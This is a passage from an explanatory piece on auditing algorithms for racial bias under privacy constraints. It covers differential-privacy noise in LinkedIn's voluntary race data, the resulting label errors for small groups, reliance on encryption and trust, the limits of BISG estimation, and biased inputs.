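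Small samples could show a gap in the wrong direction even without the noise added to protect privacy, so weakening that protection would not have solved the problem. In one test, Black people were 7 percentage points more likely than White people to be predicted to reoffend. More than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of the samples of 500.

LinkedIn adds its noise earlier, to each voluntary answer. Its ε of 4.5 allows a factor of about 90, which is weak protection, so Osoba and colleagues rely on encryption and deletion for most of the system's privacy. Even so, the noise can make the labels for small groups unreliable. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 volunteers are Native American. At LinkedIn's settings, about 950 of them keep that label, but about 1,040 other people receive it by chance, so more than half of the volunteers labelled Native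 American belong to another group. An analyst can correct for this on average because the error rate is known, but the corrected result is less precise.

### Trust, small groups and biased inputs

Encryption can stop LinkedIn's product team from reading the testing team's race estimates, but LinkedIn controls both teams. It also has members' surnames and locations, so it could run BISG outside the protected system. The voluntary answers presumably remain on file for future tests. People therefore still have to trust LinkedIn to follow its own procedures, much as they do with ordinary access controls. An independent organisation would make misuse harder, but He and colleagues point out that nobody has settled who qualifies for the role or who should supervise it.

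Outsiders also have to trust the published result, because LinkedIn's system doesn't show an outside auditor that the company entered the right data. Encryption can make mistakes harder to find, because testers cannot inspect individual records to see why a result looks odd.

These methods don't increase the sample size for small groups. LinkedIn merged three groups to get enough data for its ranking test, so the average could have hidden a problem that affected only Native American members. BISG adds uncertainty for groups whose surnames and neighbourhoods are not distinctive. Auditors may not be able to use it in Europe. Osoba and colleagues note that European countries lack both shared ethnic categories and the kind of census tables the method needs.

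Finally, encrypting a calculation does not remove bias from the data. If volunteers have better results than other members, their encrypted answers will still be unrepresentative. If the outcome is a poor measure, as spending was for the care-management score, even perfect race data will not correct it.
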